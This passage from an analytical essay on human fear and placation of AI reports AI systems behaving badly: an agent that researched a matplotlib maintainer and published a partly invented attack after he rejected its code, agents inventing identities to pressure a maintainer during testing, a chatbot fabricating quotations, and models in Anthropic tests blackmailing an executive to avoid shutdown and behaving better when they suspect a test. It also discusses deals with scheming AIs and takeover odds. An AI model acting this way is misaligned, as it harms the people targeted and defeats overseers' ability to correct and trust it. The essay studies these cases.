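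The personas often talk about spirals, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas. Users help them spread through texts called "seeds" and "spores", which can bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A text on a public forum might also reach a later model's training data, so a devoted user could help the persona survive when the company retires the current model.

Both these users and the people who delete critical tweets think that public writing can shape, or at least inform, later models. The users try to add something to the record, while the people deleting tweets try to keep something out. The usual way of telling fear from other motives doesn't work here, because either group might change its behaviour on learning that no future model would read what it posts. Asking what they expect to happen if they stop would reveal more. A devoted user might say that the persona would be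 lost, while a frightened one would talk about what might happen to them.

The available descriptions point mostly to devotion and hope. In a comment under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a writer who appears to be Lopez says that most of these people feel "energized and hopeful", as if a new era were beginning and they were special for being part of it. The writer attributes much of their effort to this sense of importance, which the AI had reportedly encouraged, and to altruism. The comment doesn't mention anyone who posted because a persona had threatened them.

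The commenter had tried to say that most cases were harmless but couldn't honestly do so. Lopez thought that mental illness, brain injury, heavy drug use and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible, but also found successful developers and former sceptics among them. These impressions come from people who posted in public, so they can't show how common the behaviour is or how it affects users who keep it private.

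Critics have mostly accepted Lopez's observations and argued about the word "parasitic". In *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, nyx (2026) praises the fieldwork as deeper than anyone else's but rejects two of the essay's claims. *Persona Parasitology* notes that the comparison with parasites has been mainly descriptive and does not hold in places, and asks what it predicts. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* argues for a wider definition that covers any system that uses people merely as a means. It compares these people to ants infected by a fungus that makes them climb to a height suited to spreading its spores, whether or not the fungus is conscious.

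A persona doesn't need a plan, or even a mind, for its texts to spread. If only some personas happen to produce texts that include a request to share them, those personas will become more common on forums and perhaps in training data. Chain letters spread in the same way, but many of them promise good luck to people who copy them and threaten bad luck to people who don't. The personas' texts seem to spread with only the promise.

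A persona can be parasitic even if its user consents, because people can willingly do things that harm them, as the commenter under Lopez's post observes. But consent still makes a difference to the kind of influence the persona has. Yitz gave up a few tweets out of fear and felt bad about it, while the users Lopez studied wrote and posted texts for their personas, apparently gladly.

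## The AI agent that attacked a software maintainer

In 2023, a commenter replying to Yitz expected that few people would hold back from criticising AI until an AI had publicly retaliated. Three years later, an AI agent (a program that acts online with little human direction at each step) published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

The man was Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to its code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Volunteers like Shambaugh decide whether to accept these proposals, which are called pull requests.

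### From a closed request to an apology

The agent was called MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, a new open-source platform that lets a language model browse the web, write code and post online for days at a time. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog traced the agent's profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. Crabs and lobsters are a running joke among OpenClaw's users.

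On 10 February 2026, the agent submitted a small change that was supposed to make matplotlib run faster, and Shambaugh closed the request. He gives two reasons in his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in every new contribution, because its volunteers can't keep up with machine-written code. The project had also set the task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and he spent longer measuring it and writing it up than he would have needed to make the change. He wanted a newcomer to learn from the task, and that lesson would be wasted on an agent.

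The agent then wrote an article of about 1,100 words on Shambaugh's "gatekeeping" and published it on its own website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the article to 11 February. The agent had reviewed his past contributions to matplotlib and searched the web for personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and speculated that he felt threatened and was protecting his fiefdom. It invented some of the details. It then posted a link to the article under the closed request and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

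The other maintainers were not impressed. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) quotes Jody Klymak, who wrote, "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, urged the agent to behave and try to understand the project's AI policy.

Shambaugh answered the agent directly and politely. He told it that people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other, and wrote, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." Ordinary courtesy is a better explanation for this than placation, because somebody trying to appease the agent would have conceded something. In the same reply Shambaugh called the article "a wholly inappropriate response", and he kept the request closed.

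On Wednesday the agent posted an apology that began by admitting it had "crossed a line". The agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the results. In a later comment, it wrote that it had received guidance to settle issues with maintainers and not to waste tokens arguing. It also seemed to claim that it had given itself this guidance, but Shambaugh advised against reading much into such a confused statement.

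### The news article with invented quotations

On Friday, 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the case. It attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page.

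Ars Technica withdrew the article after an hour and 42 minutes, going by the times in its *Retraction* (2026). The notice says only that the story "did not meet our standards", which led some readers to think the attack on Shambaugh hadn't happened. Ars Technica admitted in a separate editor's note, quoted in PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. The site's senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility.

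This was the second time in a week that an AI had put falsehoods about Shambaugh on the web, and he had done nothing to provoke it. But he thought Ars Technica's response showed accountability working as it should. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to blame, while nobody yet knew who was responsible for MJ Rathbun.

### What the operator said

The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. They described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to look for bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. They also told it to set its own reminders for nearly everything, including checking for mentions of itself, and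 to keep a blog so the operator could follow its work without receiving messages. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

The operator said most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, they usually told it something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the sentences before and after it deny involvement, so the operator probably left out a "not". After the agent told them about the angry reaction, they replied, "you should act more professional". They didn't explain why they let the agent run for six more days.

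The operator also published the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md. At the start of each session, an OpenClaw agent reads files like this one, which describe who it is supposed to be. The owner can write the file, and the agent can edit it.

MJ Rathbun's file contained the line "Your a scientific programming God!" The file instructed the agent to have strong opinions, support free speech and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" forbade being an asshole and leaking private information, and called everything else "fair game".

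Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. People who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate jailbreaks, but the file contains none, and it doesn't tell the agent to take revenge. It describes a proud, combative programmer, and when somebody refused the programmer's code, the model produced the kind of rant that such people post. Shambaugh gave much the same explanation when Weiss interviewed him on 9 March for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026). He didn't think the agent had gone far outside its instructions, since a model trained to predict text takes on a role and keeps it coherent.

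If this is right, the agent's grievance was no more real than Sydney's. But the agent had a website and a GitHub account, which Sydney lacked, so it could act out the story in the real world.

### Who decided to attack

People began to doubt the agent's independence as soon as the story spread. Willison (2026) thought the article looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce unprompted, but noted that the agent's owner could easily have told it to write it. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) pointed out that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. Shambaugh put odds on three possibilities.

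| What may have happened | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% | It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and its long posts appeared too quickly for a human to have researched them |
| The operator ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages at any time and waited six days to come forward |
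| A human posed as an agent, or produced the article in an ordinary chat session | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and many people pose as bots |

The GitHub activity record is the best of this evidence because it doesn't depend on the operator's word. It makes the last possibility very unlikely, since no human submits code at regular intervals for two and a half days. It is much weaker evidence about the second. The article appeared eight hours into the run and took up an hour or two of it, and an operator who wanted an attack only had to type one sentence. Shambaugh conceded to Weiss that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

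The operator controlled the agent and could have arranged some of the other evidence. This includes the copy of the personality file that the agent published, which matches most of the operator's version, and the agent's comment that the advice to stop arguing came only after the attack. The Register reported that somebody had taken the article down, but couldn't establish who. This weakens Shambaugh's inference that nobody was watching the agent closely, which he based on the article staying up after the agent had apologised.

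The operator's possible motives don't settle the matter either. A troll would probably have attacked more than one person and not apologised so soon. But someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story starting to spread widely, and the coin's creators could profit from the publicity. Shambaugh suspects they were outsiders who saw an opportunity.

People had posed as AI agents before. MJ Rathbun had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that much of the impressive AI behaviour there was really human activity. An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, put the human share at 54%. One commenter on his blog thought the attack was too unlike the agent's other posts, and suspected it was written by a person who identified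 with the character and was hurt when matplotlib rejected the agent.

Evidence from later in the year makes the operator's story easier to believe. In August 2026, AISI, the British government's AI testing body, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents had acted against real people and organisations while it was testing their hacking skills with some safety filters off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents invented online identities to press a project's maintainer to approve malicious code. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison, the attempts were unsuccessful and the institute knew of no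 real-world harm.

So agents can start pressuring a maintainer without anyone asking them to. This doesn't prove that MJ Rathbun did, because the models were different and probably more capable, and they were working on a hacking challenge. Shambaugh's 75% seems a fair estimate, but it is one man's judgement, and someone who won't give their name has much of the evidence that could confirm it.

Even by their own account, the operator had given up the chance to prevent the attack. The agent had a combative persona, a blog and standing instructions not to ask for permission, so it could attack someone without being told to.

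Shambaugh argues that the agent's degree of autonomy makes little difference to the rest of us. Either the operator ordered the attack, which means harassment has become easy and hard to trace, or the software attacked a person who stood in its way without being told to. He is right about the harm, since the article would read the same in either case.

The difference matters more to someone wondering whom to fear. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought it much more likely that a human wanted to punish him and scare other maintainers into line, and complained that blurring the distinction between human and machine actions lets people blame their own bad behaviour on a machine. If so, a maintainer who gave in would be placating a person hiding behind an agent, with no way of knowing it. In the experiments with robots that gave orders, the robot's authority probably came from the university.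 An operator can do the reverse and make a human threat seem to come from a machine.

### Pressure on a gatekeeper

Shambaugh called the article an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The supply chain here is the free software libraries, such as matplotlib, that programmers build their products on. A harmful change to one of these libraries can reach a very large number of computers, and the maintainers who review each change are one of the main protections against this. In Shambaugh's reading, the agent tried to get its code accepted by punishing the reviewer for refusing it, and a more dangerous agent could use the same pressure to get harmful code accepted.

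The placement of the agent's link supports him. The agent posted it under the closed request, with an appeal to judge the code, where the other maintainers would see it and could overrule him. But the agent didn't warn Shambaugh beforehand or offer to remove the article if he changed his mind. That makes the article hard to tell apart from plain retaliation, and Shambaugh himself used the word "retaliatory" in March. A model imitating an indignant programmer would also write such a post whether or not it expected it to work.

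By then he had also become milder about the article's contents. In his posts he calls it defamatory, but he told Weiss that he didn't consider it libellous. In his view, the untrue parts did no serious damage to his name, and some of the true parts would be damning only if the author were a person. Shambaugh thought it wrong to reject someone's work because of the class of people they belong to, and good that humans can protest against it in public. He didn't think the same protection extended to a machine playing a role.

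The agent's article persuaded some readers. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to the article without his reply or the full discussion. The case shows how an agent that can only write might punish someone by getting human readers to think less of them. It can make claims far faster than readers can check them.

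Shambaugh worried more about people with more to lose. In his first post, which PC Gamer quotes at length, he asked what the agent could have made him do if it had found something shameful. He wrote that many people have reused usernames and public accounts that an AI could connect, and asked how many would pay $10,000 to someone who messaged them and knew about their affair. He also warned that "living a life above reproach will not defend you," because an agent could invent the affair and illustrate it with a fake photograph.

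MJ Rathbun's behaviour supports only part of this forecast. The agent showed that software can research a stranger, write a personal attack and publish it within hours, but not that it can run a blackmail scheme, which requires more restraint. Blackmailers have power over their victims only while they keep the secret. This agent published everything at once, so Shambaugh then had nothing to gain by giving in.

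But an agent, or a criminal using one, could learn to send the message first. Human blackmailers have always found people who will pay, but the time each victim took limited them. Shambaugh expects that one person with a hundred agents could reach thousands of people. Unlike Roko's AI, such agents could also punish one person where the others would see it.

He also wondered whether ChatGPT, reviewing his next job application, would find the article, "sympathize with a fellow AI" and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. This worry resembles the fear of the permanent record. Even without sympathy, a model that treated the article as accurate could pass on the accusation, much as later chatbots passed on Kevin Roose's reputation. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. He attributed this to the sensitive subject, but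 two of his commenters said people had filled the agent's pages with text that makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue.

### Whether anyone gave way

The attack won the agent no concessions from matplotlib. The agent had complained that the maintainers closed its request for reasons other than the quality of the code. That was true at the time, but they later discussed the change further and decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to merge, even from a human. The rule requiring human involvement was in force before the agent submitted its request, and the maintainers didn't make an exception after the attack.

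Shambaugh told Weiss in March that he was more excited about volunteering than before the attack, and that he was "never fearful at all". He had recognised almost at once that the author was a machine, and found that reassuring. A furious article by a human might have meant that an unhinged person was fixated on him and could turn up at his door.

All four beliefs behind basilisk-style fear were at least plausible in the maintainer's position. An agent was acting against him, it had information about what he had done, it could hurt his reputation, and accepting its code would probably have kept the article from appearing. He wasn't afraid, because he knew roughly how much harm such an agent could do and judged that he could bear it. Most people in the earlier cases faced a smaller danger but had a much vaguer idea of its limits.

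Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, as he says. He had used AI coding agents and followed the spread of OpenClaw. He had been careful about what he posted publicly, had his details removed from the databases of companies that sell personal information, and had frozen his credit reports. He also had hours free that same day to write his side of the story. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he warned. He also had colleagues who backed him and a written rule to apply, which someone who maintains a small project alone does not have.

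Onlookers didn't rush to appease the agent. The people who vandalised its pages were clearly not afraid of it, and most of the comments under Shambaugh's posts are rude about AI agents and their owners. The readers who took the agent's side seem to have done so because they believed its story, not because they feared it. A few people did think of the basilisk. PC Gamer's writer dreaded the smugness of the basilisk's believers, and a commenter joked that the basilisk "was always going to have a priesthood". Another commenter made the case for placation, telling Shambaugh, "If you treated the AI nicer, they wouldn't have said anything bad about you." The next person to reply took it as a joke.

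Some maintainers have become stricter about AI contributions, but for other reasons. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had recently stopped paying rewards for bug reports because so many were worthless. He told The Register that he thought humans were forwarding what chatbots had written. These people often argued when he dismissed a report, but he couldn't recall a personal attack, and he would have banned anyone who made one. Shambaugh estimates that such "slop" has grown at least severalfold. Maintainers may now close agents' requests faster because they are tired, or accept more of them because they find the code has improved.

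The case therefore shows that retaliation against a real person has happened, though there is some doubt about who chose it, and it doesn't establish a lasting chilling effect. The condition the commenter set in 2023 has been met, but the best-documented response came from the target, who published four posts about the agent under his own name. A maintainer who quietly accepted an agent's code to avoid the same treatment would have no reason to write about it, so anyone could see the accepted code on GitHub without learning why it was accepted.

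## Promises that AI companies make to their models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the models it retires, partly because some had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. A company has far more power over a model than Yitz or Shambaugh had, since it can retrain the model or switch it off. A company that makes concessions anyway may be placating the model or just treating it decently.

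### The blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company and could read company email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that an executive was having an affair. VentureBeat quotes the message Claude sent the executive, Kyle Johnson, on the day of its planned shutdown. Claude named the people who would receive details of the affair and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

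*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Nolan calls DeepSeek's rate the lowest, but VentureBeat reports rates as low as 65%.

The researchers had designed the scenario to produce this result. They wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas an agent in a real office could usually complain to someone or look for a compromise. Anthropic also says that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival ethically when it could.

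Even so, some of the variations are hard to dismiss. Models still blackmailed Johnson when the replacement shared their goals, so the prospect of replacement was enough. Explicit instructions not to use people's private affairs as leverage cut the rate from 96% to 37%. The researchers also had Claude judge whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it thought it was a test.

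Johnson was fictional, so the tests can't show whether a real person would have given in. The researchers told VentureBeat that they hadn't seen this behaviour in real use. The attack on Shambaugh came eight months later and wasn't blackmail.

Anthropic now reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which The Next Web (2026) dates to October 2025, blackmails anyone in the test. These are the company's own results, and its longer account gives reasons for caution. The company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 then blackmailed almost nobody, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training.

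The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are therefore better evidence. But the blackmail test was widely reported, so those models may have been trained on accounts of it, and the 2025 results suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic says its checks can't yet rule out Claude choosing to do something catastrophic.

### What Anthropic promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every model it had released to the public, and of future models that it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model has about how the company develops and uses later models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

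Anthropic gave four reasons:

1. Some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
2. Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears.
3. Researchers can still learn from old models.
4. "Most speculatively", the models might have preferences or experiences that count morally. This is the question of model welfare.

The first interview was a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic did both.

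Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model. In its interview, Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement but wanted to keep sharing its "musings and reflections". The interviewers suggested a blog, and Anthropic gave it one for at least three months. Staff review each essay and can veto it, but they post the rest unedited. Anthropic has not promised the same to other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises with each one.

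In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger TheZvi called the original promises "excellent first steps" and wanted more ways to keep old models accessible. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more sceptical. It suggests that interviewing a program that Anthropic trained to give fitting answers may be like a pastry chef asking his croissant if it's flaky.

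### Whether resistance paid

Someone could read this history as a successful threat. Models resisted replacement, and a few months later the company promised to preserve them. Later models will probably learn about both events from their training data and might conclude that resistance works. A model that concluded this would have a reason to resist again and ask for more.

An employer who offers severance pay to everyone it dismisses isn't giving in to anyone, even if it does so partly because bitter employees sometimes steal files. The terms are public, and a worker who leaves quietly gets the same as one who might have caused trouble. The employer would be giving in if it paid only the worker who had copied the files and threatened to publish them.

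One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the company would have made the concession without the threat. The threat gained nothing if the company would have made it anyway, but a company that concedes only because of a threat shows that threats work.

Opus 3's blog was not a concession to a threat, since the model asked for it calmly and threatened nobody. Neither were the changes that Sonnet 3.6 requested. The promise to keep models' weights is harder to judge. Anthropic listed the safety risk first among the downsides of retiring models, and wrote that making retirement less troubling to them was a "valuable lever" for reducing it, so the promise is partly a response to resistance. But Anthropic also called the promise "small and low-cost", so the interests of users and researchers might have been reason enough to make it. Only Anthropic knows whether it would have made the promise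 without the safety risk.

The timing suggests that fear wasn't the main motive. According to Anthropic's own scores, its newest model had already stopped blackmailing people when the company made the promise, and the company did more for Opus 3 two months later. Anthropic could still have been worried about future models. But the earlier models had used blackmail to try to stop their replacement, and Anthropic still retires models. It responded to the blackmail mainly by training later models not to do it, so a model that learned the full story would have little reason to think that blackmail works.

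A company could make this clearer by committing in advance to give nothing in return for threats, while keeping its promises to models that haven't made threats.

### Paying an AI to confess

Some researchers want to go beyond promises and make deals with AI models. The fullest proposal is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris wrote in June 2025. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely when their developers can't trust them. A schemer is an AI that works against its developers while pretending to cooperate, and an early schemer is one with at most about a 1% chance of eventually gaining significant control of the future.

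The company would offer such an AI a donation to a foundation, whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that its aims conflict with the company's, stop sabotaging safety research and point out security holes. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless.

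A simple calculation shows why the proposal concentrates on weak AIs. Suppose that an AI would get everything it wants by taking control and nothing if it tried and failed. It thinks a takeover would succeed with probability p, and that people would keep their side of a deal with probability c. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept a share s of everything only if

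c × s > p, which means s > p/c.

| AI's chance of taking control | Smallest share if it fully trusts people | Smallest share if it thinks they are 50% likely to pay | Smallest share if it thinks they are 10% likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | No offer is enough |
| 60% | 60% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

One percent of everything is still an enormous amount. But many AIs might have goals that take far fewer resources to satisfy, such as their own well-being or progress on animal welfare, and Stastny and his colleagues think deals could suit a wide range of AIs.

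An early scheming AI could instead help a later, stronger AI take over and hope for a reward. Like Roko's readers, it would have to predict what a mind that doesn't yet exist would do for its helpers. Redwood Research points out that people have an advantage over the later AI because they already exist and can agree on terms in advance.

Getting an AI to believe the offer is harder. Researchers often lie to models, and the story of Kyle Johnson was one of those lies, so a model offered money for a confession has good reason to suspect another test. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies never fake this kind of offer. He also suggests that they reserve a string of text for statements they guarantee to be true, and block everyone else from using it.

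Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. A compliance officer would review every use of the special text and publish a report each quarter. The company would save the weights of its deployed models so it could later compensate any that had suffered by helping it. However, the draft does not firmly commit the company to compensating them, and it allows some deception in safety tests.

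Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small trial in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of deceiving its testers. Some offers included up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections to Fish. If this holds for other models, a way to complain may be worth more than a payment, and it gives a model no reason to make threats.

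### Whether a deal rewards scheming

Redwood Research suggests paying only AIs that are actually scheming and able to help. This is meant to stop harmless models from claiming the reward, but it leaves an AI that has never sabotaged anything with nothing to offer in exchange. The deal fails the test that Opus 3's blog passed, because the company wouldn't have paid without the danger.

Gun buybacks also fail this test, because they pay only people who own guns, yet few people would call them extortion. The owner hands over the weapon, so the payment reduces the danger. But if the scheme is permanent and pays more than a new gun costs, people would buy guns just to sell them.

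Transformer raises the same worry about confessions. If a company offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might decide to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later. A reader of Redwood Research's proposal worried that an AI could also exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms. The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer that an AI takes a risk by confessing, because its developers may modify it or withdraw it from use. That risk makes both scheming for the reward and honest confession less attractive.

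It is better to judge a deal by comparing an AI that sabotages its developers and then confesses with one that was honest throughout. If the first ends up better off, the deal rewards sabotage. Finnveden's third proposal avoids this by compensating any AI that knowingly helps people at its own expense, whether or not it has ever schemed. Stastny and his colleagues also consider offering deals to a broader set of AIs, partly to set a good precedent.

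Delaying a reward also helps, because nobody could mistake it for a ransom once the AI can no longer threaten anyone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk* would first get safely through the arrival of superintelligence and then "re-balance the moral scales". The commenter would even give an AI that wanted paperclips a bathtub full of them, since its bad training wasn't its fault.

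### A superintelligence as judge

Another argument for treating AI well is that a later, much more powerful system may judge people by how they behaved. This argument is closer to Roko's basilisk than anything Anthropic has said.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, the information systems researcher Van Belle (2026) asks readers to imagine that alien ships will reach Earth in 2040, having intercepted all our broadcasts. He asks whether people would keep fighting wars or try to become better before the aliens arrived. He considers the possible arrival of a sentient superintelligence an almost perfect parallel, and lists eight moral principles that it might hold. One, which he calls "recurprocity", is that it would treat humans well in the hope that its own, more powerful successor would treat it well.

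This gives the superintelligence a reason to be kind only if its kindness affects the successor. The successor might not follow its example, and a superintelligence that expected to control its successor, or never to have one, wouldn't need to set an example. Van Belle has high confidence in recurprocity, but equally high confidence in a conflicting principle, that a superintelligence would put its own needs before those of humans. He admits that there is no empirical evidence for any of the eight principles, and offers his confidence levels mainly to start a discussion.

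Another of his principles is that a superintelligence would distinguish between individuals rather than blame everyone for what some people did. He includes a sample scorecard of people's contributions to its development. Roko's AI also judged people by their contribution, but Van Belle doesn't threaten anyone with torture, and his judge might be compassionate. Contribution is an odd thing to score, though, since he has little confidence that a superintelligence would favour its creators. The "many gods" objection applies here too, because a different judge might think best of the people who tried to delay its development.

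Finnveden argues more modestly that an AI has less to gain by seizing power if it expects people to treat it reasonably well, so people should show that they intend to. This doesn't require the AI to take revenge for past treatment, because it would be considering its own prospects. It also gives an individual no reason to flatter a chatbot. Companies and governments would instead need to behave in a way that an AI could check.

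Young argues in *Jemal Young's Shortform* that such sympathy is risky because the smartest models will probably be both the most dangerous and the best at convincing people that they deserve moral concern. People who care too much may then protect the systems they should most fear. One reply was that this is a reason not to build an AI that would both deserve rights and be hostile. Young's warning is a good argument against giving a model more power because it is eloquent, but a much weaker one against storing its weights.

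### Too little or too much

TheZvi reports that people who care deeply about model welfare find Anthropic's efforts "anemic", while those who don't care think the company is being stupid and perhaps putting people in danger. TheZvi, who takes the concerns somewhat more seriously than Anthropic does, thinks the company does far more than other labs.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. A commenter under *Sympathy for the model* objects that the document presents Claude's moral status as an open question. The commenter thinks a fully aligned AI would care only about people and would turn down moral concern for itself. On this view, telling Claude that it might deserve such concern implies that it might be selfish, and training on the document could make it so. Others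 replied that an AI that shared their values would care about its own welfare, because they do.

Critics who call the measures too weak often question whether anyone can find out what a model wants. Anthropic relies heavily on asking its models, but TheZvi notes that roughly the last five Claude models have warned the company not to trust their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 warned that it would be reluctant to criticise Anthropic or say "anything that sounds like self-preservation". It had the most positive attitude of any model in its welfare interviews, but only 17% of its conversations in the Claude app were positive, compared with 26% for Opus 5.

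Opus 5.5 also showed less interest in having a say in its own training, a change Anthropic says it didn't intend and can't explain. Early in training, 40% of the model's answers weakly supported giving it a lasting memory. By the end, almost none supported this for the model's own sake. Anthropic has promised to ask its models what they want before retiring them, but its training can change what they ask for.

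## What the cases share and where they differ

Only one of the AI systems in the eight cases below punished a real person for opposing it, and he didn't give in. The most frightened people had read about an AI that didn't exist or a chatbot that couldn't reach them.

| Case | Did the agent exist? | Could it retaliate? | What people did | Likeliest motive | How the idea spread | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
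| Roko's basilisk | No | No | Mostly rejected it; a few lost sleep | Fear, in those few | A ban, mockery, news and television | People who retold it |
| Laboratory robots and companion apps | Yes, though people controlled many of the robots | No | Hesitated, obeyed or stayed longer | Pity, authority, curiosity | Participants met the machines directly | App companies |
| Bing's chatbot | Yes | Barely, since it could only write | Mostly shared its threats; a few held back | Curiosity in most, fear in a few | Screenshots and news | Journalists; Microsoft, from any silence |
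| Politeness as insurance | Yes | Not in any known case | Typed "please" and "thank you" | Good manners and habit | Jokes and surveys | Publishers of the surveys |
| Silence aimed at future models | Not yet | Unknown | Avoided using or criticising AI | Fear mixed with guilt | Forum posts and jokes | AI companies, if they hear fewer complaints |
| Spiral Personas | Yes, as characters | Not in any known case | Wrote and posted on their behalf | Devotion and hope | Texts that users shared | Chatbot companies, if users stayed longer |
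| The agent that attacked Shambaugh | Yes | Yes, by publishing | Refused its code and publicised the attack | Confidence in a rule and in colleagues | Blogs and news | Possibly the creators of a cryptocurrency |
| Anthropic's promises to its models | Yes | Only in tests | Preserved and interviewed models | Caution and moral concern | Company announcements | Users, researchers and perhaps the models |

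Eight cases that attracted attention can't show how common the fear is. But they suggest that people don't fear an AI in proportion to what it can do. Shambaugh knew roughly what an angry article could do to him, whereas a worried reader can imagine a future AI doing anything.

### Silence, concession and labour

If people are afraid to criticise AI, its faults stay hidden for longer. Companies and lawmakers hear fewer warnings, and other users don't learn what to avoid. Staying silent takes so little effort that even a faint fear could be enough to cause it. Yitz deleted tweets, another commenter said that possible retribution affected their incentives, and datawitch knew a few people who avoided AI altogether. These are a handful of reports from more than three years, and nobody has measured how many other people held back.

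A concession has to come from someone with authority, such as a reviewer who approves code or an engineer who grants an agent access to a system. It could do much more harm than a deleted tweet, because one approval can put bad code on a great many computers. None of the eight cases includes a concession made out of fear of an AI. Matplotlib refused the agent's code, and the agents in the British government's tests failed to get theirs approved. Many people obeyed the robot supervisor in Manitoba, but probably because of the university behind it.

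Human pressure has worked on a software maintainer, though. In 2022 several accounts complained that Lasse Collin, who ran the compression tool XZ Utils almost alone, was too slow, and urged him to share control. He shared it with a helpful contributor called Jia Tan, who later hid a back door in the software. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance in March 2024. Collin seems to have been tired rather than afraid, but an AI agent could post the same complaints.

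Labour requires the most lasting fear, because people have to keep working for the AI after the first fright. The clearest examples involve very little work. Roko said he was buying lottery tickets, and Horosphere suggested that a forum post might count as appeasement. Horosphere also refused to work on AI safety, so fear can lead people to withhold labour as well as provide it. The users who wrote for their Spiral Personas did far more work than either of them, but apparently out of devotion rather than fear.

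### What surveillance does to readers

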